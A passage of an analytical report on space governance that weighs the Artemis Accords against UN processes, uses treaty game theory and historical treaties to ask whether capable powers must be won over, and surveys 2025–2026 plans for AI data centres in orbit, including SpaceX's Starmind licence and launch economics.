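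The group continued to meet online between the annual sessions. In the spring of 2026 it asked Freeland and Ahmed for a consolidated draft, which was to reach governments in all the UN's official languages by early September. It also agreed to hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, before the next session and to aim for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026) transcript.

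This schedule became less certain in June 2026, when the parent committee, COPUOS, failed to adopt a report and so left its subcommittees without an agreed programme for 2027. It gave Italy, which holds the chair, the job of getting members to agree on one by the General Assembly's session in October. The dispute was not mainly about mining, but it could still delay the working group, which needs time on the subcommittee's agenda to finish its work.

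Even if the group succeeds, it will produce recommended principles, not a treaty. They would be no more binding than the Accords, but every member of COPUOS would have had the chance to block them.

### Whether the Accords bypass the UN

Critics have argued since 2020 that the United States should have taken its proposals to the UN. In *Science* that October, Aaron Boley and Michael Byers urged other governments to state their objections openly. They worried that if many states accepted the Accords, the American interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty would prevail without real negotiation. States with the money and rockets to go first would then have written the rules, and the rest would have had to sign or be left out.

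The pattern of signatures supports part of this criticism. The United States and its chosen partners settled the text in 2020, and the 70 states that signed later could only accept or reject it. Argentina, Brazil and India all argued for common heritage in the 1970s, yet all three have signed the Accords, which contain no benefit-sharing. They may have changed their minds about the principle or concluded that they could no longer get it.

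Defenders of the Accords reply that signing was voluntary and that the text takes nothing away from states that stay out. The space lawyer Christopher Newman judged most of it "uncontentious" because it largely repeats treaties that the signatories have already accepted. Membership also lets small states take part in practical discussions they would otherwise miss, which is Peru's stated reason for joining. Signatories can still support the UN's role. The Czech Republic, which joined the Accords in 2023, told the legal subcommittee in 2026 that COPUOS was the "primary and most legitimate forum" for legal questions about space, according to the UN transcript.

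Negotiating through the UN instead was unlikely to have produced a mining code in time for the first missions, since the committee could not agree on its own report in 2026. Its procedures also never stopped powerful states from pursuing their own ends. Wedenig and Nelson cite a declassified American intelligence memorandum of September 1971 about the Soviet draft of a Moon treaty. Officials thought Moscow had proposed it "largely as a time consumer", and the United States would support it anyway. The memorandum suggests that a UN negotiation can be less open than it looks, though it is only one document, and the bargaining that went on until 1979 is hard to explain if nobody meant it seriously.

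The defenders are more convincing about coercion, because ignoring the Accords only weakens a state's claim to work with NASA. But the critics have the stronger argument about authorship, since a state that signs has no procedure for changing section 10 or 11 if it dislikes how they work in practice. The UN draft gives signatories another chance to influence the rule on extraction. If COPUOS attached conditions to that rule that the Accords lack, the signatories would have to decide which text to follow.

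## Must an agreement win over the capable powers first? The treaty record

Seven of the eleven launch powers have signed the Artemis Accords, and none has ratified the Moon Agreement. Two agreements are too few to show whether, or in what sense, rules for space work only if their drafters first win over the states able to break them. Treaties on the seabed, the ozone layer and nuclear testing offer more evidence, and economists have a theory of when states accept limits.

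### Three versions of the claim

The claim that an agreement must first win over the capable powers has three versions. The drafting version is the most demanding and requires those powers to draft the rules themselves. Under the weaker joining version, anyone may draft the rules, but the capable powers must join before the rules take effect. Under the non-opposition version, the weakest, the capable powers may stay outside as long as they do not block the text or work against it.

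Each version describes something an agreement needs, which may not be enough for it to succeed. The two superpowers helped draft the Moon Agreement for nine years and it still failed, so their participation in drafting is clearly not enough. The absence of opposition is not enough either. The American government did not order its diplomats to resist the treaty's influence until 2020, and by then the parties had still not set up a mining regime.

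China is a weak counterexample to the drafting version. It had no part in writing the Outer Space Treaty but acceded to it in 1983, when doing so still left it free to do nearly everything it wanted in orbit. A stronger counterexample would be a capable power that gave up something valuable under rules it had no hand in shaping, and such cases are hard to find.

### The smallest group that gains by restraint

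The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) worked out the basic problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The paper begins with ice hockey and quotes a player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. He said that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Schelling generalised this to any number of identical people who each choose between restraint and doing as they like. Each does better without restraint, whatever the rest do, yet all would be better off if everyone held back.

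Schelling then asked how many people must hold back to be better off than if nobody did, assuming nobody else joins them. He called this minimum k. A smaller group loses by holding back. When k or more people hold back, they gain, but the people outside the group gain more.

Suppose there are ten launch powers, and each would lose 3.5 units of benefit by refraining from an activity in orbit. Each power that refrains gives 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten, including itself. If m powers refrain, each of them ends up with m minus 3.5 units, and each of the others gets m.

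| Powers that refrain | Result for each member | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Here k is four, because each member loses 0.5 if three powers join but gains 0.5 if four do. A fifth power would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out, so it stays out, although all ten would be much better off if everyone refrained.

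If a hundred states without rockets also sign, their signatures don't change anyone's result, because those states have nothing to refrain from. The treaty still makes each of the three launch powers 0.5 worse off, so each of them would do better to leave. The other states could change the result only by bringing something else, such as money or the power to refuse trade.

The example assumes that outsiders don't change their behaviour, which favours the agreement. Schelling illustrates the harder case with whaling. If enough ships outside an agreement hunt without limit, no group of ships gains by holding back, however large it is, because the outsiders take the whales that the members spare. Whether members gain then depends on how many ships stay outside. He contrasts this with a lighthouse, which a few shipowners can profitably build no matter how many others use the light. A limit on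 computing in orbit could resemble either case, depending on how easily outsiders can expand to replace what the members give up.

### Why members stay in

No court or police force can make a state stay in a treaty, so the treaty has to be worth staying in. The economist Scott Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual two-part test. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

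In the example, only a group of four passes both parts. If one of the four left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop. The power that left would then get nothing, instead of the 0.5 it gets as a member or the 3 it would get if the others carried on. Each member stays because the agreement would collapse without it. With five members this no longer works, since a power that leaves can count on the other four to continue. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the general mechanism as a carrot and a stick, where the group does more when a country joins and less when one leaves.

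A threat that everyone will stop if anyone leaves probably would not hold all ten together. Carrying it out would drop the deserter from 6.5 to zero, which should be enough to deter it, but the other nine would also lose the 5.5 that each would still be getting. They would be more likely to renegotiate and carry on. Barrett's 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons* gives this as the reason that agreements among many states are so much harder than agreements between two. Harsh punishments usually hurt the states that impose them, so nobody believes the threat.

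The results are discouraging for large agreements. The abstract of Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reports that treaties can do little to improve on going without one when many countries share the resource. Later work by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, which the 2026 paper cites, found that under common assumptions about costs and benefits a stable agreement has at most four members, however many countries there are. (The four in the example comes from the cost of 3.5, so the match is a coincidence.)

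Large agreements are possible in this theory, but mostly where they achieve little. If the cost of refraining in the example rises from 3.5 to 9.5, all ten powers must join before anyone gains. A treaty among all ten is then stable, because it would collapse if any of them left, but each gains only 0.5 from it. Barrett (1998) similarly proves, in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, that a self-enforcing treaty can hold some 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperating are small.

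All of this concerns limits that a state would prefer others to obey while it does as it likes. With many other rules, each state wants to do what the others do, just as drivers keep to the same side of the road without much policing. Barrett complains that scholars often treat hard cases as if they were of this easy kind. The Accords consist largely of easy rules, such as telling each other where landers will touch down, so the number of signatures they have attracted is little evidence of whether states would sign a text that made them give something up.

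### When some powers count for more than others

Schelling assumed identical players, but launch powers differ greatly. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, a 2022 paper, varies the size of countries in a model of this type and finds that a country gains by joining only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. A small country therefore stays out of an agreement between two much larger ones and still enjoys the benefits. The stable group consists of the two largest countries or, if the second is much smaller than the largest, possibly the largest and the third.

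Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, applied the idea to space. In their model, operators can pay to bring satellites down at the end of their working lives from a crowded band of orbits 900 to 1,000 kilometres up. Whoever pays bears the full cost, but everyone with satellites in the band shares the benefit. Singer and Musacchio tested all 4,096 groups that twelve satellite owners could form, counting Europe as one owner, and found 1,280 of them stable.

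The stable group that removed the most satellites had six members, the three biggest launchers and the three smallest. It achieved 46 per cent of what all twelve launchers would have achieved by acting together. The largest stable group had eight members, but seven of them were the smallest launchers, and it achieved only 30 per cent.

The biggest launcher in the model made about a third of all launches, so it had the most to lose from debris. In the best group, it paid all the other members to do more than they would have done on their own. If a capable power has the most at stake, it may want limits more than anyone and be willing to pay for them, so the others may not have to win it over.

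The exact figures deserve little weight. Singer and Musacchio call the work preliminary, and they chose a very low discount rate of 0.25 per cent a year, which makes collisions centuries from now worth preventing today. The model also assumes that states can make the payments and trust each other to do so. Even with different assumptions, a treaty's effect would still depend on how much of the activity its members account for.

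### The law of the sea

The best comparison for the Moon Agreement is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, which applies the same common heritage principle to the deep seabed. By 2017 it had 168 parties, while the Moon Agreement had 17. In *Governing the Global Commons*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Zecevic (2017) tries to explain the difference by testing six expectations from each of two schools of thought about international relations, realism (which stresses power and rivalry) and liberal institutionalism (which stresses the mutual gains from shared rules). Zecevic finds that the two schools explain the difference equally well, which is hardly surprising with only two treaties to compare.

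One difference is that the convention offered states much more. It confirmed the right of coastal states to control fishing and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Barrett describes how Iceland had extended its own fishing limit in stages from three miles to 200 between 1930 and 1975, and says the wider zones put most of the world's commercial fisheries under national control. The convention also protected freedom of navigation, for which the United States had once been willing to accept seabed rules it disliked.

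Even that was not enough for several industrial states. The United States voted against the convention in 1982, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. Developing countries supplied nearly all the early ratifications. The convention needed sixty ratifications, from any states, to take effect. It received the sixtieth in November 1993, so it was due to take effect a year later with hardly any of the states able to mine the seabed.

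By then both groups had reason to bargain. The treaty gave the developing countries a seabed authority, but nobody with mining technology would fund it, and the industrial states faced a treaty that was about to take effect without them. In July 1994 they agreed on a supplementary text that in effect rewrote the seabed part. It removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer that American critics had opposed since the 1970s. It also gave groups of states with large interests the power to block decisions in the authority's council, and reserved a council seat for the United States if it joined. Germany, Japan, France, China, Britain and Russia all joined the convention between 1994 and 1997.

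This sequence supports the drafting version of the claim, because the seabed rules attracted most of the capable powers only after those powers had rewritten them. But it contradicts the joining version, because sixty other states ratified first. Their ratifications created the deadline, and the rest of the convention gave the industrial states something to gain. The Moon Agreement's five ratifications put no comparable pressure on any state.

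The United States had complained most about the convention, and the 1994 text made changes it had asked for. It signed that text, but the Senate has never consented to either document. The changes did bring in nearly every other industrial state. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, including in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. Within days The Metals Company applied for a permit, although its subsidiaries already held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority. In January 2026 the American government shortened the licensing procedure.

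A capable power that stays outside can therefore offer companies a way round the rules, and companies that had been working within the system may take it. Members still have some leverage, because a mining company also needs ports, processing plants and customers, and the convention bars its parties from recognising claims made outside it. It is unclear whether members will refuse the metal when it is offered to them.

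### Who must ratify before a treaty takes effect

Negotiators have written entry-into-force clauses in very different ways.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Five, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | January 1967 | October 1967 |
| Moon Agreement | Any five | December 1979 | July 1984 |
| Law of the sea convention | Any 60 | December 1982 | November 1994 |
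| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Eleven, with two thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |

Schelling uses k for the smallest number of participants who gain by restraining themselves even if the rest do not. A well-chosen entry-into-force clause binds no state until a group at least that large has ratified, so no state has to accept the limits before the others. The Moon Agreement's clause requires ratification by any five states, so a capable power that ratified could be bound while its rivals were not.

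The nuclear test ban treaty goes to the opposite extreme. It cannot take effect until all 44 states named in its annex ratify it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The requirement was meant to ensure that no state with a possible route to nuclear weapons could stay outside the treaty. At the end of 2025, nine ratifications were still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

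This is the purest application of the joining version, and the treaty is still not in force after three decades. The clause gives each of the 44 states a veto, including states such as Egypt that have never tested a weapon. Before anyone signed, India objected that the clause made the treaty depend on its consent when it had already said it would not join, and it blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority, but the treaty still needed India's ratification to enter into force.

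A universal clause can work in a model with ten identical powers, since each knows that its own refusal would block a treaty it wants. But real states differ, and if one would lose more than the others by joining, or hopes to be paid for its consent, the treaty cannot take effect until that state agrees. The Outer Space Treaty avoided this problem because its clause named only three states, all of which already wanted the text.

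The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, does not name any states that had to ratify it before it took effect. Under *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme, it needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals in 1986. A single state could block it only if it used more than a third of the total, and small users could not bring it into force by themselves. Because the threshold was based on consumption, the protocol needed the capable powers as a group but did not depend on any one of them.

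Kyoto's negotiators also weighted their entry-into-force clause, in their case by emissions, but it worked less well. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, the protocol needed the remaining large emitters more. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Canada and Japan then insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land as a condition of ratifying. Russia had already received an allowance well above its emissions. The protocol reached its threshold partly because it required less of the states whose ratification it needed.

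### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The entry-into-force clause only got the Montreal Protocol started. To keep members and attract others, the protocol banned trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and products containing them. From 1990 it also paid developing countries' compliance costs through a fund, to which richer parties had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

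India's case shows how trade restrictions and payments worked together. India was planning to expand its production of CFCs, the main chemicals concerned, and at first refused to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that it joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking because parties could not trade with it, and it had been promised payments. China had joined the year before. Both count as capable powers here because either could have undone much of the other parties' work by expanding its own output.

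The example of the ten launch powers can show why a trade ban changes so much. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. With four members, the next power still does better outside, where it gets 2 instead of 1.5. With five, it gets 2.5 either way. With six, it gets 3.5 if it joins and 3 if it stays out, and the advantage of joining grows with each new member until all ten are in and none wants to leave.

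This is why the two-thirds clause matters. A trade ban imposed by a few small states would not pressure anyone to join, and in the example a group of four or five would never grow. If the treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined, the ban can bring in the rest. Barrett argues more generally that sanctions make each country want to join if enough others have.

The parties never had to impose the ban on trade with outsiders, because the threat was enough. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because carrying it out would also have served the parties' own interests. Without a ban, production would have moved to countries outside the protocol, and members' factories would have lost business for nothing. The same threat helped with compliance. When Russia said it might not meet its obligations, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade, and this worked.

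Barrett argues that a treaty that can keep states in can usually also get them to comply. A state can escape a treaty's obligations by withdrawing, so the largest temptation is to leave, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that will also discourage smaller breaches. The Kyoto negotiators spent most of their effort on how much each country would cut its emissions. Their main penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but the offending country could bargain for an easier target in that period or decline to join it.

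The ozone problem was unusually easy, as Barrett concedes. Replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the skin cancers it would prevent, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes once a ban created a market for them. Inspectors could also check a shipment of refrigerators for CFCs, but the parties found it impractical to restrict goods made with CFCs that didn't contain them. A trade ban is much weaker when a product carries no trace of how it was made.

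Even with those reservations, the Montreal Protocol is the strongest evidence for a modified joining version. Not all the capable powers had to join first, but enough of them did to account for a sufficient share of the activity. They also had a penalty ready for states that stayed out and money for those that could not afford to join.

### The price of winning them over

Powerful states may also join an agreement because it requires nothing of them. Nearly every country has joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and Barrett calls compliance with it perfect, but the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may be a milder case. States keep most of the treaties they join, and Barrett reports one explanation, that they mainly join treaties whose terms they would have followed anyway.

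An agreement's success therefore depends on whether it changes how the capable powers behave. The number of capable powers that join and the total number of signatures are both poor measures of this. Barrett sets three conditions for a climate treaty: countries must join, they must comply, and the terms must require a substantial change in what they do. Trying to meet one condition tends to make another harder to meet. Weaker terms attract members but require less change, and stronger penalties for non-compliance make members want weaker terms.

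It may be sensible to accept weaker limits in exchange for wider participation. Barrett compares treaties that are "narrow but deep" with those that are "broad but shallow", and prefers the broad kind for problems where wide participation lowers the total cost, such as climate change. A modest limit on everyone can achieve more than a strict limit on a few who cause only a small part of the problem, provided the modest limit actually restrains someone.

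The Accords do poorly by this measure, at least so far. Five states have landed spacecraft softly on the Moon: the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan. The United States, India and Japan have signed, but the United States wrote the text, and no signatory has yet had to give up a landing site or a deposit of ice because of the Accords. This record is consistent with critics' claim that the United States wrote the rules to suit itself.

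The treaty record fits the theory but does not prove it. Half a dozen treaties on different subjects, negotiated over thirty years, are not enough to isolate the effect of a single clause. Montreal and Kyoto differed in their penalties for outsiders, but they differed at least as much in the cost of compliance. The Moon Agreement's failure had several causes, including the lack of anything to mine. The comparison also leaves out treaties that nobody finished because a capable power refused to negotiate, and these would presumably strengthen the case for winning such powers over.

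### Conduct under treaties the powers have not joined

Winning over outsiders would matter much less if they followed a treaty's rules anyway, and sometimes they do. In 1983 President Reagan, who had rejected the law of the sea convention, announced that the United States would follow its rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the ocean, which he regarded as largely a statement of existing law. The American navy has relied on those rules ever since. But the United States had already wanted those rules, and Reagan expressly left out the ones on the seabed.

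The test ban treaty is a more interesting case because it asks states to give up something they once did regularly. The five original nuclear powers carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea is known to have carried out a full nuclear test explosion. The signatories built most of a worldwide monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect, so a state that tests can expect the others to find out.

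It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty existed, and both had enough data from earlier tests to maintain their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. France and China, however, stopped in 1996, as the negotiations ended. The treaty probably made it more embarrassing to resume. That gives the major powers some reason not to test, but it is a weaker constraint than a legal duty and lasts only while they see little need to test.

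The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what can happen when they do see a need. More than 160 states joined, without the United States, Russia, China or India. For years the ban seemed to influence outsiders too. Most of the legal trade in these mines ended, and American governments restricted their use for long periods. Then Russia laid large numbers of them in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the ban. They had joined believing they could do without mines, but Russia, which had never joined, changed their minds.

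## 2025 and 2026: which states and companies could put AI computing in orbit

A limit on computing in orbit would need to cover the United States and China, the states that could do most of it in late 2026. Any of the eleven launch powers could probably orbit a satellite carrying a few AI chips. Matching a large data centre on the ground would take a rocket that can lift tens of thousands of tonnes a year at low cost. No state has one yet, but the American company SpaceX is closest, and it now has a licence to build the satellites.

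### The Starmind licence

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies to American satellite operators. On 25 November, the FCC authorised up to one million "orbital compute modules", which SpaceX calls Starmind. The order, DA 26-1273, describes the decision as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026).

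SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. The FCC sets such deadlines so that a company cannot hold frequencies that others want to use, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The early deadlines are lenient, but if SpaceX only just met each one, it would have to launch 500,000 satellites in the last two years, or 250,000 a year. It launched about 2,500 of its Starlink internet satellites in 2025, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

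CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that under the licence, the satellites will communicate mainly by laser, through the Starlink network, and may use radio only for backup and emergencies. They may fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, though SpaceX had asked for orbits as high as 2,000 kilometres. The FCC wanted more information, so it deferred a request to move some old satellites into disposal orbits, including orbits around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere.

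According to the FCC's February notice of the application, SpaceX plans different versions of the satellite for different orbits, so the number of satellites will be a poor guide to how much computing they do.

The American Astronomical Society, the satellite operator Viasat and Amazon's satellite subsidiary asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plans for avoiding debris, but held that effects on the environment and on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. It also declined to conduct an environmental review, citing its October 2026 decision that operations in space fall outside American territory for the purpose of such reviews, according to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, must still assess the effects of the rockets. The FCC did not consider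 whether the satellites would make money, compute efficiently or stay cool enough to work.

In the order, the FCC cited AI as a reason to approve the project, saying that Starmind could attract investment and support American leadership in the field. None of the reported conditions limits how many chips a satellite may carry, which models it may run or who may use it. That is unsurprising, since the FCC's main job is to manage radio frequencies. National Law Review's *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026) pointed out in March that data centres in space raise questions about how far the agency's authority extends. The United States is internationally responsible for whatever SpaceX does in orbit, but this licence gives it no particular control over the computing.

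### The other projects

According to Smith, the Secure World Foundation lists nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American. The American companies need FCC approval for their radio links, and by 25 November only SpaceX had it. The FCC said it was still reviewing other proposals.

The table shows the main projects. Apart from Starmind's licence, the details come from Forethought's study and describe the position in May 2026.

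| Project | Design | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX, United States) | Up to one million separate satellites linked by laser | Licensed in part; first satellite due by 2033 |
| Project Suncatcher (Google, United States) | Satellites with Google's own AI chips, flying in tight clusters | Announced in November 2025; radiation tests of the chips on the ground |
| Blue Origin (United States) | Separate satellites | Planned |
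| Starcloud (United States) | Modules of about 40 megawatts docked to a central spine | One 60-kilogram test satellite launched in 2025 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation (China) | Group of satellites | Twelve satellites operating |

The Chinese project is the only one of these with a working group of satellites. It has run Qwen3, a language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, in orbit. The American projects have larger plans but less hardware in space. Starcloud's test satellite carries an H100, a chip that Nvidia designed for data centres on the ground. In a filing to the FCC, Starcloud cites the satellite's launch and $13.1 billion in letters of interest from large cloud computing companies. These letters do not commit the companies to buy anything, so they are weak evidence of demand.

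In comments on one application for orbital data centres, the Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to make the applicant analyse its system as a whole, including the cumulative risk of collisions. It pointed out that nobody has defined the "lightly used" orbits that such applications refer to.

In March 2026 Nvidia announced a version of its AI hardware meant for use in space, so a company does not need to design its own chips to put AI computing in orbit.

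### What computing in orbit would cost

The main attraction of orbit is energy. A satellite can follow the line between day and night around the Earth and stay in almost continuous sunlight, where a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. The satellite needs no permission from local authorities and no connection to a power grid, which American developers may wait five years to get. But companies can also avoid the grid on the ground. The AI company xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, got a data centre in Memphis running in 122 days with the help of its own gas generators.

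Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing on the ground and in orbit over five years, about as long as the satellites would last. A gigawatt is the output of a large power station.

| Case | Launch cost per kilogram | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the power grid | – | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and gas | – | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and batteries | – | $42.5 billion |
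| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, bullish | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Chips and other computing equipment cost $25.6 billion in every case, which limits how much even very cheap launches can reduce the total. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, orbit is about 5 per cent cheaper than the cheapest option on the ground. That difference is well within the error of such a model, so the result is best read as rough parity. The median and bullish cases also assume equipment that is 17 and 54 per cent lighter, respectively, than that used in ground data centres.

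Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram when the study appeared. Its launch figures imply that a gigawatt of orbital computing weighs roughly 40,000 tonnes. Launching that much at that price would cost about $60 billion, more than twice the price of the equipment inside.

The hope of reaching $100 per kilogram depends on Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX is developing. Its booster lifts it off the ground, and its upper stage, called the Ship, reaches orbit. Forethought assumes that the two together cost $90 million to build and that each flight costs another $5 million. If SpaceX used both only once, a flight carrying 200 tonnes would cost $95 million, or $475 per kilogram. Flying each booster ten times but each Ship only once would reduce this to about $228. If both flew ten times, a flight would cost $14 million. It would carry only 150 tonnes, because the Ship needs fuel to land,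 but the cost would still fall to about $93 per kilogram.

Ten flights is a modest target compared with SpaceX's Falcon boosters, which have typically flown around 15 times and at most 33. But SpaceX reuses only the booster on Falcon, and the Ship has to survive the much hotter return from orbit.

### How soon it could happen

In Forethought's slow case, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030. By 2031 SpaceX has 18 Starships, each flying every six days. Their 1,095 launches that year put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. Forecasters expect companies to build perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2030, so computing in orbit would still be a small part of the total.

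In the fast case, rapid rocket reuse begins in 2027, SpaceX has at least 48 Starships by early 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts of computing are running in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought considers it unlikely that a meaningful share of computing will be in orbit before 2030, but credible that much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s could be there. These estimates assume that AI does not transform the economy first. Forethought also thinks chip supply may become a tighter limit than rocket supply.

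EconoTimes reported on 1 November 2026 that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected the company might add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027. That would be more than twice what would go into orbit in 2031 under the slow case.

### Why running models comes before training them

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Companies spread the work over thousands of chips, which must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue, so the connections between them must be extremely fast. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres. Forethought estimates that this is orders of magnitude less than training needs.

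Running a finished model for users, known as inference, is much easier to divide among satellites than training. One satellite can answer a request on its own, and the signal takes only a few milliseconds to travel between the ground and a low orbit. Radiation also does less harm during inference. It can flip bits in a chip's memory, but an operator can periodically reload a finished model from a clean copy, whereas an undetected error in training might spread through the model.

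Two of the projects aim to make training in orbit possible. Google wants its satellites to fly a kilometre or less apart, where laser links might reach one or two terabits a second (a terabit is a thousand gigabits), but the satellites would have to hold a tight formation and aim their lasers precisely. Starcloud's modules would be physically connected, so they would not need to do either, but assembling them in space would require work on a scale nobody has attempted. The first large systems will therefore probably run models trained on the ground.

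### The sceptics' case

The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the plan to launch a million data-centre satellites "a fantasy" and predicted that it would not happen, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). One of his reasons is that satellites are hard to cool. Space is cold, but a vacuum insulates like a thermos flask, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away. He accepts that many small satellites might together carry enough radiators, but expects this to be difficult and expensive.

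Forethought is more optimistic about cooling. The radiators on the International Space Station, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought calculates that light carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 watts or more per kilogram, partly because chips can run warmer than a station with people on board. NASA has built and tested similar panels on the ground, but nobody has flown radiators that perform this well at the scale required.

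By the study's figures, if radiators were no better than the space station's, a gigawatt in orbit would cost another $3.5 billion at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. The total would be $38.5 billion, more than all but one of the ground options. At $50 per kilogram, the extra cost would be $1.7 billion, and orbit would keep its cost advantage. Poor radiators would therefore delay orbital computing until launch prices fell further, but would not rule it out.

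Repairs may be the harder problem. A chip that fails in orbit stays broken, whereas a technician on the ground would replace it, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go unused. Based on failure rates in a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips, the study assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year, which would leave a satellite with about 62 per cent of its computing power after five years. The cost estimates allow for this loss, but nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit.

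SpaceX has warned investors that its plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026). The warning is more cautious than Musk's claim that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, though companies routinely list such risks for legal reasons.

The sceptics are most persuasive about the full million satellites. If each lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep the number steady. Four gigawatts would be a much smaller project, and the objections to it are mainly about cost.

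### Starship and its rivals

By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times. SpaceX had caught boosters at the launch tower and reflown one. The upper stage, Ship, had failed on three flights in a row in early 2025 and then made two controlled descents into the ocean, but SpaceX had never caught or reused a Ship. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem.

SpaceX aimed to finish development by late 2026. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) includes a photograph of Starship returning to Earth, and the caption indicates that SpaceX was still making test flights on 14 November. Starship must return to be reused, but the costs depend on the Ship flying again many times with little repair. The fast case needs rapid reuse in 2027, which leaves SpaceX very little time to achieve this.

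SpaceX's competitors are further behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn landed a booster for the first time in November 2025, but it carries only 45 tonnes to low orbit, and the company has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. Matching the 1,095 Starship flights in the slow case would take about 3,650 New Glenn flights in a year, or ten a day, each discarding an upper stage. Blue Origin has announced a version that would carry more than 70 tonnes, perhaps in 2027. China's Long March 9 should carry 150 tonnes, as much as a reusable Starship, but Forethought does not expect it to fly before 2030 to 2033. The space agencies of Europe, Japan and India are not developing anything comparable.

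### How few actors matter

For the next few years, large-scale computing in orbit depends mostly on SpaceX. The company builds the rocket and the satellites, runs the network that would connect them and, since acquiring xAI, also trains leading AI models. Forethought worries that this could concentrate a great deal of power in one company. SpaceX also has a reason to build data centres in orbit at a loss, since it could establish itself in the market before anyone else has a comparable rocket. Other companies with large plans would probably have to buy launches from SpaceX, their competitor.

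SpaceX in turn depends on the American government for launch approvals as well as its radio licence. The FAA's current approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough to put about half a gigawatt of computing in orbit. Even the slow case needs more than seven times as many launches. The Trump administration has ordered agencies to speed up launch licensing, so the FAA may well raise the limit, but that would be a government decision.

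Four companies on the Secure World Foundation's list are not American. Some may come from countries without their own rockets, and a company can buy both launches and chips abroad. But as long as only American and Chinese rockets can carry data centres into orbit in bulk, such a company would need one of those two countries to launch them.

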